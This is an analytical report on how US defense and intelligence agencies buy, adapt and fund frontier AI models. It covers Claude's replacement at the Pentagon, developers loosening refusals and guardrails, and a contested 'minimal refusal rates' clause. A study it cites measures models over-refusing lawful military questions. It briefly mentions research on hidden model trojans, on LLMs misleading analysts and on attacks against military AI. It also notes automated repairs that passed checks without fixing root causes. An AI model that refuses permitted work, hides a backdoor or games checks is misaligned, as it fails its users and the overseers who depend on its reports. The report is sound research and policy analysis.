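Intelligence agencies rented commercial clouds long before they used frontier models. In 2013 the CIA signed a cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $600 million. In 2020 it chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for a successor that could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. The NSA has a separate contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed a cloud deal with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion.

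These sums are ceilings, and they cover storage, databases and ordinary computing. Agencies could use the same contracts to pay for frontier models, since cloud companies also sell access to those, but the amount spent this way isn't public.

Amodei lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's uses at the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos model in spring 2026. Mythos reportedly had strong cyber warfare abilities. At the time, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was trying to remove Anthropic's products. OpenAI says its agreement excludes the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies, and that serving them would require a new agreement. It isn't public whether OpenAI has signed one.

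Much else about this market is secret, including the number of users, the prices, the model versions, and which agencies buy from which developers.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon employees are more likely to use a frontier model on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, than on a classified network. The portal is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. When it opened with Gemini in December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude. ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, so Google had the portal largely to itself for almost nine months.

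The War Department says more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, or about two-fifths of its intended users. They sent "tens of millions" of prompts, or roughly 15 to 75 per person, which is at most three or four a week. Presumably some people use it all day, while many others tried it once or twice. The computing bill for this much use would be small by the standards of a frontier developer.

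OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon has said more features will come over time. It is meant for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administrative work. One suggested use is filling out travel forms.

Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September disagreed about how useful the portal is. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at staff work that hadn't gone through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil had no API (a way for other software to send requests to the model), didn't work inside an email inbox, and didn't let users build agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence).

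The last complaint is odd, because the Pentagon had said in May that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and in July its trainers were teaching sailors to build them. "Agent" can mean anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that works alone for hours, so the Pentagon may be counting simple ones that the official would not. The official may also have lacked access to a feature that others had. The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do.

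### Replacing Claude

Claude's removal is the best available test of how hard it is to change suppliers on a classified network. After Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). That period ended in late August.

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American, but getting its models into place took much longer. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI wasn't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Michael acknowledged that some companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work, according to SecurityWeek. Tech Times' *The Pentagon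 Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June.

On September 10, Michael said the move was about 90% complete. All the work in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago," and the rest was due to move by the end of September. Michael didn't say what the percentage measured, which could be computer systems, users or the volume of work. The remaining work could include some of the hardest cases.

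The clearest public sign that the Pentagon finished replacing Claude came on October 11, when Palantir's Sankar told CBS that it had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Sankar said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nemotron, and that application developers could choose among them. Palantir supplies Maven, so Sankar should know what happened there, but may know less about classified systems that Palantir doesn't run. Palantir also profits if customers believe they can swap models easily, and Sankar said in the same interview that this ability was driving the company's commercial growth. A Pentagon statement that every system had moved off Claude would be stronger evidence.

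On this evidence, the transition took about seven months, slightly longer than Hegseth had allowed. That's fast for military software, especially during a war. Palantir's design probably helped. When a model runs behind another company's software, engineers can replace it while users keep the same screens and data. The engineers still have to get the new model approved, rewrite instructions that worked well with the old one, and check whether it makes different mistakes. An agency that had built its own tools directly around Claude would have had more to redo.

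The network's isolation also made it easier to replace Claude. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might interfere with its software, but the company couldn't reach the copy on the network, so it couldn't withdraw it overnight. The military could keep using Claude while engineers prepared the alternatives. With an ordinary online service, the supplier could have cut off access on the day the contract ended.

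The price of replacing Claude isn't public, and neither are any tests comparing the models on military tasks. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to present the switch as a success. Users may also have been comparing the new models with an outdated version of Claude, since the Pentagon probably stopped installing new versions after it decided to remove the model.

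Mythos may be an exception. The NSA reportedly kept using it despite the ban, perhaps because the agency found no other model adequate for its cyber operations. A developer whose model can do something its rivals' models can't would be much harder to replace than one that supplies a good general assistant.

For general work, the next change of supplier should be cheaper. Much of the cost of replacing Claude came from having no approved alternative ready, but the Pentagon has now cleared several developers for its classified networks, and Palantir's users can already switch between their models. A company without approval still faces a long wait. ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil after the Pentagon announced the addition in February, even though that portal is unclassified. The Pentagon can more easily make developers compete with one another once they have approval, which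 should help it negotiate prices and terms of use.

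## How defense customers change the models and the work around them

Palantir could replace Claude within months, probably in part because the leading models do much the same things. Each starts as a general product, and military users get either that product or a version the developer altered late in development. The timing matters for the steering hypothesis because a developer can loosen a filter for one customer without changing the model everyone else uses, but changing early training to suit the military would affect every customer.

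### Where a customer can change a model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text and picks up most of its knowledge. A defense agency could supply text for this, such as technical manuals and old intelligence reports, but there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has pretrained a model for one. Secrecy and cost are both obstacles. Models can repeat passages from their training data, so the government would probably have to treat a model trained on secret reports as secret too, and the developer couldn't sell it to anyone else. Anthropic's research and training compute in 2025 also cost roughly 2,000 times what CDAO obligated to the company that year.

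Later training can cost much less. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to example questions. In reinforcement learning, people or other models score several answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A few thousand examples can change a model's tone, how it formats reports or how readily it refuses requests. For an intelligence agency, the examples might pair raw reports with summaries in its house style.

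Refusals have two sources. Later training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and separate filters can block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that filters are much easier to change or remove than trained behavior.

A customer can also change the data and instructions a model receives without changing the model itself. Engineers might connect it to an Army maintenance database, so that it looks up a truck's repair history before it answers, and write standing instructions about which manual to follow. If they disconnect the database and delete the instructions, they have the commercial model again.

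FitzGerald and colleagues tested how often ordinary models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and used another model to sort the responses into answers, refusals and vague deflections. GPT-5.2 answered 4% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude 4.5 Opus 39% and Grok 4 42%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most, at 67%.

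These rates would greatly overestimate how often models refuse requests in everyday military work, because the veterans picked questions likely to provoke refusals. The models tested are also older public versions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable.

EdgeRunner had further trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, for military tasks. The military version answered 3% of the veterans' questions, the same as the original. This suggests that training can teach a model a good deal about the military without reducing its refusals. A customer that wants fewer refusals may have to ask for that separately.

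### What the developers changed

| Product | Known or reported difference from the commercial model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Fewer refusals on classified material; better with intelligence documents, some languages and cybersecurity data | Anthropic's own description |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | None in the model as first offered | A press report from February 2026 |
| OpenAI's models on classified networks | OpenAI runs its own filters; any further training is unknown | OpenAI's own description and a heavily redacted contract |
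| Google's Gemini for government | Google removed some restrictions | A press report without details |
| xAI's Grok for government | xAI removed some restrictions | The same report |
| Defense Llama | Further training on military doctrine, law and policy, with fewer refusals and a more formal tone | Scale AI's own description |

Claude Gov has the clearest list of changes. Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it built the models from government customers' feedback. They refuse to work with classified material less often, which makes sense because an ordinary model might mistake a page stamped "top secret" for a leak and decline to summarize it. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models when Anthropic announced them in June 2025. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models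 could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

Anthropic doesn't say how it made the changes. Better command of a dialect usually takes further training, while fewer refusals could come from training, filters or instructions. The company says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement contains no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements are. The NSA has access to Mythos, possibly under a different arrangement. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the agency had negotiated exceptions with Anthropic, but these may cover only the terms of use, in which case the model itself could be the standard one.

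Much less is known about Google and xAI. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that both companies accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses and "even removed some model-level restrictions." This could mean that they retrained their models or only that they switched off some filters. OpenAI also said that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. But it named no company and was defending its own deal, so its statement is weak support for the claim about Google and xAI.

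OpenAI also accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil, but it offered the military the same ChatGPT that anyone else can use, with the standard guardrails, Albergotti reported in February 2026. OpenAI thus gave up the right to forbid lawful requests, though its model may still refuse them. OpenAI may have changed the product before it reached the portal in August.

For classified networks, OpenAI says it isn't providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work." It could still adapt its models substantially within these limits. For example, it could provide a model that has safety training but refuses less than the consumer version, or it could loosen a minor safeguard.

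A company can adapt another developer's open-weight model for defense customers without the developer's involvement. Meta published Llama 3 as an open-weight model, and Scale AI, a data and software company, trained it further to make Defense Llama for US national security users. The training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale's engineers adjusted the tone with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from people's ratings, according to DefenseScoop (2024). According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama*, the model's answers follow the writing style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

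Scale openly wanted fewer refusals. Dan Tadross, who runs its public sector business, told DefenseScoop that an officer who asks for help in an exercise and gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop shut. He said the company needed "to find a way to minimize those refusals." This was more than a year before the Pentagon made a similar request to OpenAI.

Defense Llama's quality is hard to judge. The Intercept (2024) examined an advertisement in which the model gave advice on destroying a building, and Scale defended the ad by saying that its marketing isn't meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately. If so, the advertised answer isn't good evidence of whether the training worked.

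### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates." The request appeared in a document labeled "P00003," an expanded version of the 2025 prototype agreement. It came to light in September 2026, in the contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through its lawsuit. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicated that the company had agreed that day to a version called P00003.

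The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Before publishing, its reporters asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the document with the clause was the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

A few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI for comment, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, then called the outlet and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. The lawyer later said the document "was not the final version." Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract.

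OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it.

OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked, but it is less clear whether OpenAI agreed. The best evidence that it did is the document signed on February 6 and the lawyer's first answer. But contract staff can reuse a number such as P00003 for successive drafts, so the two sides may have signed a different text from the one the government released. The lawyer may also have checked only that the file came from the contract folder. Albergotti's report fits OpenAI's version, since OpenAI announced a ChatGPT with standard guardrails for GenAI.mil on February 9. It would have been odd to promise minimal refusals and then offer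 the ordinary product three days later, unless the clause was meant only for a different deployment.

The government could settle the question by releasing the executed P00003 with that passage uncovered. OpenAI had been sparing with contract text before. In March, when it was defending its deal for classified networks, it published only short extracts and didn't answer requests for the specific language, according to The Intercept (2026). (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, but the disputed papers came from the government.)

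The military has a reasonable case for fewer refusals. An analyst who needs a summary of a captured bomb-making manual has a lawful purpose that a consumer model can't verify. But a model that refuses less could also be more willing to help with an unlawful order, because it usually can't check who is asking or why. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" also doesn't specify a number, so if OpenAI had accepted it, the two sides could have argued for months about whether refusing one request in fifty met the standard.

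### Government units, engineers and partners

Defense customers also affect whom a developer hires and what those people work on. Anthropic has a public sector team under Thiyagu Ramasamy, who announced Claude Gov, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Gov Models for National Security Customers*. Google has had a public sector subsidiary since 2022. OpenAI gathered its government work under the name OpenAI for Government in June 2025, and xAI launched Grok for Government a month later. A public sector unit sells products and manages security paperwork. It also passes customers' complaints to the engineers, and its managers' success depends partly on getting those complaints fixed.

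OpenAI has agreed to put staff much closer to military operations. Under the amendment of February 27, 2026, its engineers can work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, according to The Intercept. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as cyber warfare. The engineers' job is to help government employees set up and use the company's AI. OpenAI says safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop."

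An engineer working in a military command could learn in a week which requests the model refuses, which reports it misreads and which databases it can't access. Much of that would be classified, but the engineer could still tell colleagues in general terms that the model handles long tables badly, and fixing that would help accountants too. The number of engineers isn't public, but even a hundred at $1 million a year each would cost $100 million, or 0.2% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

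Developers also reach the military through partnerships. In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril, a company that makes drones and other weapons, announced plans to combine their technology to defend against enemy drones. Anduril was to supply data on drone threats for training the models, which would help operators interpret fast-moving information and decide how to respond. This is one of the few announced cases in which military data would train a frontier developer's models. But the companies described a narrow defensive task, and there is no public sign that the data went into ChatGPT's general training. OpenAI has since promised to keep its models off devices in the field, but that promise covers its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, and the statement doesn't mention Anduril.

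Specialist contractors can earn much more from adapting AI for the military than CDAO has publicly committed to the frontier developers. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract to help sift through data and support decisions, up from a $100 million deal the previous September. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quotes Tadross as saying that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract. The reported $500 million is two and a half times the ceiling of any of the four CDAO agreements. The contract covers much more than Defense Llama, and Meta gains from it mainly as an investor in Scale.

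### Whether general research has changed direction

No public record shows a developer changing its general models for the military, or delaying a commercial release while researchers finished a defense version. Both would be signs that defense work had redirected research, and a change to the general models would be the strongest.

There is some evidence of smaller effects. OpenAI wrote that it had held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and that it had been "working hard" on them. The prospect of a deal therefore took up some staff time before the company signed one. OpenAI will also join a working group that the Pentagon plans to set up with other labs and cloud providers to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

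The contracts could also influence what developers test, since the Pentagon can share its own test datasets and companies tend to improve what they measure. According to The Intercept, the companies also promised the Pentagon "threat ideation exercises," in which their experts think up ways AI could cause harm. Experts who do this for the Pentagon may carry some of its priorities into their ordinary safety work.

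Some employees object to military work, which can also affect research. Albergotti reported that OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Some employees favored the deployment so that xAI's Grok wouldn't have an advantage. Albergotti also noted that rivals could use Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms to recruit researchers who oppose military work. Losing a few senior researchers could easily cost a developer more than a $2 million order brings in.

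Still, the evidence that adaptation is a small, late step looks stronger. Federal customers often get a new model after everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers got it in August through a version of its enterprise service with government security approval, according to Defense One. If the military's needs had shaped that model from the start, the government would probably not have waited for the commercial release. A single general model can also cover a lot of government work. Anthropic described giving Claude to more than 10,000 people at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, for work ranging from nuclear deterrence to materials science.

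The quick replacement of Claude supports the same conclusion. If Anthropic had spent years training Claude specifically for military work, a general model from OpenAI or Google should have been a poor substitute.

FitzGerald and colleagues think this light adaptation isn't enough. They want closed military models that never refuse, with specialization starting in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a developer trains the model on large amounts of selected material. A frontier developer would need far more compute and staff for this than for changing filters. It would also have to repeat much of the work for every new general model, perhaps several times a year. That would be hard to justify for the sums CDAO has publicly committed.

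### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA asked the leading labs to pause work on using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. This is the clearest case of a defense agency redirecting research at frontier developers, though it doesn't seem to involve payment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused the work, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google's research had effectively stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

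The labs themselves had alarmed the government, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei was less sure than Reuters about the response, writing that it was unclear whether every lab had paused.

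The companies have not confirmed a pause in public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They also endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strange view to endorse during a voluntary pause, but they may have accepted the NSA's request while hoping to keep the pause short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more comfortable with the arrangement and said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices.

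Defense revenue doesn't explain this well. The Pentagon had canceled Anthropic's agreement and was defending the company's designation as a supply chain risk in court. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon doesn't cover the NSA. Anthropic did have some NSA business to protect, through Mythos, and all three companies have wider reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But the NSA is the main US authority on code-breaking, and a lab that had just found a flaw in internet security might well have followed its advice even if it had never sold the agency anything.

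The effects also reach ordinary customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The Pentagon had used its contracts to seek fewer refusals for its own users, but these safeguards will cause more refusals for everyone else, including some honest security researchers.

The NSA may have this kind of influence on subjects other than cryptography. According to VandeHei, the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." He said the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but didn't name them or say what the developers changed in response. Delaying a general model by even a month could affect a developer's research and revenue more than the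 2025 prototype agreements have.

The NSA is now considering permanent rules. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA has sent the companies proposals that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. If it does in this case, a mathematician at an AI company might need the NSA's approval to work on a problem that a university mathematician could study freely.

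## What DARPA, IARPA and In-Q-Tel fund

As far as outsiders know, the NSA has influenced cryptography research at the frontier developers without paying for any of it. DARPA and IARPA do pay for research, and In-Q-Tel buys shares in companies. These three organizations are a likely source of any defense money that helps create new AI abilities rather than just buying access to existing ones. But the DARPA awards with named recipients went mostly to universities and smaller companies, and the frontier developers were donors to the agency's best-documented recent AI program.

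### How a DARPA program runs

DARPA has about $4.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). It spends the money on aircraft, biology, chips and much else. The agency has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who serve limited terms, pay outside teams to do the research. The agency trusts these managers to take risks on new ideas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Directors choose broad areas, but the managers talk to researchers and then propose and run most programs, as Windham explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*. A manager with a doubtful idea can start with a "seedling," a small project meant to move it from "disbelief" to "mere doubt," in DARPA's words.

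The Exponentiating Mathematics program, or expMath, follows DARPA's usual sequence. It aims to build an AI "co-author" that helps mathematicians propose and prove new results. DARPA called for proposals in spring 2025 and accepted them until mid-July. It chose 13 teams for the first cohort, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. The program runs for 36 months from January 2026, with an evaluation every six months, according to HigherGov. The teams work in parallel on problems such as splitting a hard proof into smaller steps and translating it into a language that a computer can check. If a team falls behind, the program manager can stop paying it and spend the money elsewhere.

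DARPA programs typically last four to six years, according to *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, so expMath is a short one. DARPA doesn't operate what it funds, so before a program ends, the manager has to either find someone who will, such as a military service or a company, or release the results for anyone to use.

DARPA wants things that nobody sells yet, whereas CDAO's 2025 agreements began with products that four companies already sold. DARPA (2026) told applicants to MATHBAC, a program on how AI agents communicate, that applying existing AI tools to a field such as cybersecurity wouldn't qualify without new mathematics. Under the law on research agreements, applicants usually have to cover up to half the cost, but DARPA waived this for MATHBAC because it doesn't expect the work to lead to a commercial product.

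### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final a year later.

The organizers planted 63 flaws, mostly modeled on past ones, in real programs, including the network tool Wireshark and software that handles PDF files. The finalists' systems then ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. An input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two points, and a working repair earned up to six. Correctly linking the two added half their combined value. A system could therefore earn up to 12 points for a flaw if it submitted everything immediately,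 but only six if it submitted the same work at the deadline. Frequent wrong answers reduced the score.

In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, they had found 22 (37%) and repaired 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 using the full competition database.

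Simpler tools could have done a good deal of this. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. They also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, inputs that triggered the flaws, and it repaired 33. These were easier conditions than the finalists faced. Still, the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit language models with most of that advantage. Reliability mattered more than sophistication in the final ranking, because several systems stopped working partway through. (One of the researchers, Taesoo Kim, was on the winning team.)

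Human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 Claude Code repairs that had passed every automatic check, often because the repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause. The finalists' repairs had the same problem, mostly at lower rates.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission and puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. Many of these must have covered the same flaws, so the cost per flaw was higher. One team's system generated more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw before it crashed. Dividing the total spending by the 72 different flaws DARPA counted, planted and real, gives about $5,000 each. That may still be cheap, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for one serious flaw.

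### Which way the resources flowed

| From | To | What | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA and ARPA-H | Competing teams | Prizes across the whole contest | $29.5 million |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | The seven finalists | Credits for using their models | $1.05 million |
| DARPA and ARPA-H | The finalists | Later prizes for fixing real software | $830,000 |

The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the final. The winner, Team Atlanta, included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, came second, and the security company Theori came third. No frontier developer won a prize or, as far as the published results show, received any payment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits and technical support, and Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal.

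The donation cost the developers less than its face value because credits are valued at list price, which is higher than the cost of the computing. The teams also left much of their budgets unspent. In the scored final round, they used about $82,000 of model credits. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, roughly 70% went on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would have earned about $55,000 if the teams had paid cash.

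In return, the developers may gain some paying customers, because seven expert teams spent a year learning to build security tools around commercial models. The contest gave the teams little reason to use open-source models, and only one deployed an open-source model that it had trained further. The developers can also study the teams' methods for free, because all seven finalists had to publish their systems.

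Since the final, the teams have been looking for users. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 of them in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Trail of Bits has worked with the Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. Theori sells its system but had signed fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. One of its researchers said some organizations didn't see how the tools would work for them and others couldn't get permission to use them.

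### Other AI programs in 2025 and 2026

| DARPA program | Subject | Known money | Known or intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| expMath | An AI co-author for mathematicians | $5 million for UCLA's team | 13 teams, including UCLA and NYU |
| MATHBAC | Mathematics of communication between AI agents | $2 million for the first phase | Proposals were due in June 2026 |
| CLARA | AI whose reasoning people can check | Up to $2 million per team | Universities, nonprofits and small businesses can apply |
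| ML2P | Energy use of machine learning | Up to $5.9 million in total | Open to companies of any size and universities |
| SABER | Attacks on military AI, to find its weaknesses | Classified program | Classified program |
| AI Forge | Understanding, controlling and protecting AI | No figure in the announcement | University-led teams |

Several of the figures come from material by Granted AI, a service for grant seekers, including *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*. The amounts are small, as is UCLA's $5 million contract, even though the UCLA team includes Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians.

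CLARA is about assurance, meaning good evidence that a system will behave as intended. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes it as basic research on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. For example, a learned model might identify a vehicle in a photo, and a logical system might then apply written rules to decide what to do next. A person could check the rules even if nobody fully understood the model. According to Granted AI, teams must release their software under a permissive open-source license. A frontier developer could therefore use it without having taken part in the program.

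AI Forge involves the frontier developers most closely. DARPA announced it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. Representatives of frontier companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Universities will lead the projects, with the help of "frontier-scale compute, models, and expertise." The announcement doesn't make clear who will pay for the computing. The companies may donate it, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, or the government may buy it, in which case some of the money will reach the companies as ordinary sales.

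AI Forge could steer research, though mainly at universities. It covers subjects that DARPA thinks private companies neglect for lack of immediate commercial uses. Companies that help choose the challenges can also get academics to work on problems the companies care about, at little cost.

IARPA runs its programs in much the same way. Its TrojAI program, which began in 2019, looked for ways to detect "trojans," which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A model with a trojan might read every road sign correctly until someone puts a particular sticker on one. Another program, BENGAL, studies how large language models could mislead an analyst, for example through bias or invented facts. IARPA's spending is harder to follow than DARPA's. NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report on federal computing research,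 lists IARPA as a participant but has no line for it in the budget tables.

No direct payment to a frontier developer is confirmed in the AI Cyber Challenge or the six DARPA programs in the table. Such payments could well exist, though. UCLA and NYU are only two of the 13 expMath teams, SABER is classified, and a company such as Google could take part in ML2P. A university could also spend part of its award on access to ChatGPT or Claude. But even if one developer won the whole ML2P budget, it would receive less than $6 million.

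### In-Q-Tel's investments

In-Q-Tel usually invests a few million dollars at most, alongside private investors. It often pairs the investment with a contract to adapt the company's product for intelligence agencies. A mapping company, for example, might get $2 million and agree to make its software run on a classified network. The deal also gives the company a customer that is otherwise hard to reach.

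In-Q-Tel once owned shares in Google, now a frontier developer, through an early investment in Keyhole, which made software for viewing satellite images. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned the software into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel received Google shares in the sale and sold about $2.2 million of them the following year, long before Google trained large language models.

Outsiders can't fully check whether In-Q-Tel has a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret. A typical In-Q-Tel investment of $3 million would have covered less than three hours of Anthropic's spending in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that spending. A stake could still matter if, for instance, it came with an agreement to build something for the CIA.

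### Research budgets and the cost of training

DARPA spent about $322 million on AI research in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $324 million in 2025, according to NSTC. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting this by a quarter, to $242 million, and raising DARPA's electronics research from $731 million to about $1 billion. The AI figures cover only work that DARPA classes mainly as AI, so they might exclude AI work inside a cybersecurity program. Congress may have approved a different amount for 2026.

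Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. If one final run took a tenth of that, it cost $410 million, more than DARPA's AI research budget for the year. At a twentieth, it cost $205 million, most of the 2026 proposal. Runs in 2026 have probably cost more, since Anthropic's total compute bill has grown severalfold.

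Even across all the agencies in NSTC's tables, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, proposed 2026 funding for AI research totaled just over $2.8 billion, about two-thirds of what Anthropic alone spent on research and training compute the year before.

### Whether small grants can have large effects

Research grants are meant to pay for ideas and people's education, not training runs, and a good idea can be worth far more than it cost. The Congressional Research Service credits DARPA-funded research with contributions to the internet, stealth aircraft and personal electronics, and DARPA was also a major funder of early AI. If a $2 million CLARA project discovered a method that saved 1% of a developer's research compute, the method would be worth $41 million a year to Anthropic at its 2025 spending, and every other developer could use it too.

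The AI Cyber Challenge offers some support for this. DARPA got seven published systems for tens of millions of dollars, and the share of planted flaws they found more than doubled in a year. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, Theori's researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now." The finalists also argue that their tools are much cheaper to run than the big companies' products, though some finalists earn money from security work and so have an interest in the comparison.

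It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from DARPA's money, because commercial models got better during the same year and the organizers dropped some technical restrictions after the semifinal. The finalists' main advantage over fuzzing came from language models, most of which the frontier developers had built and paid for. The developers may have given DARPA's teams more valuable ideas than they got back.

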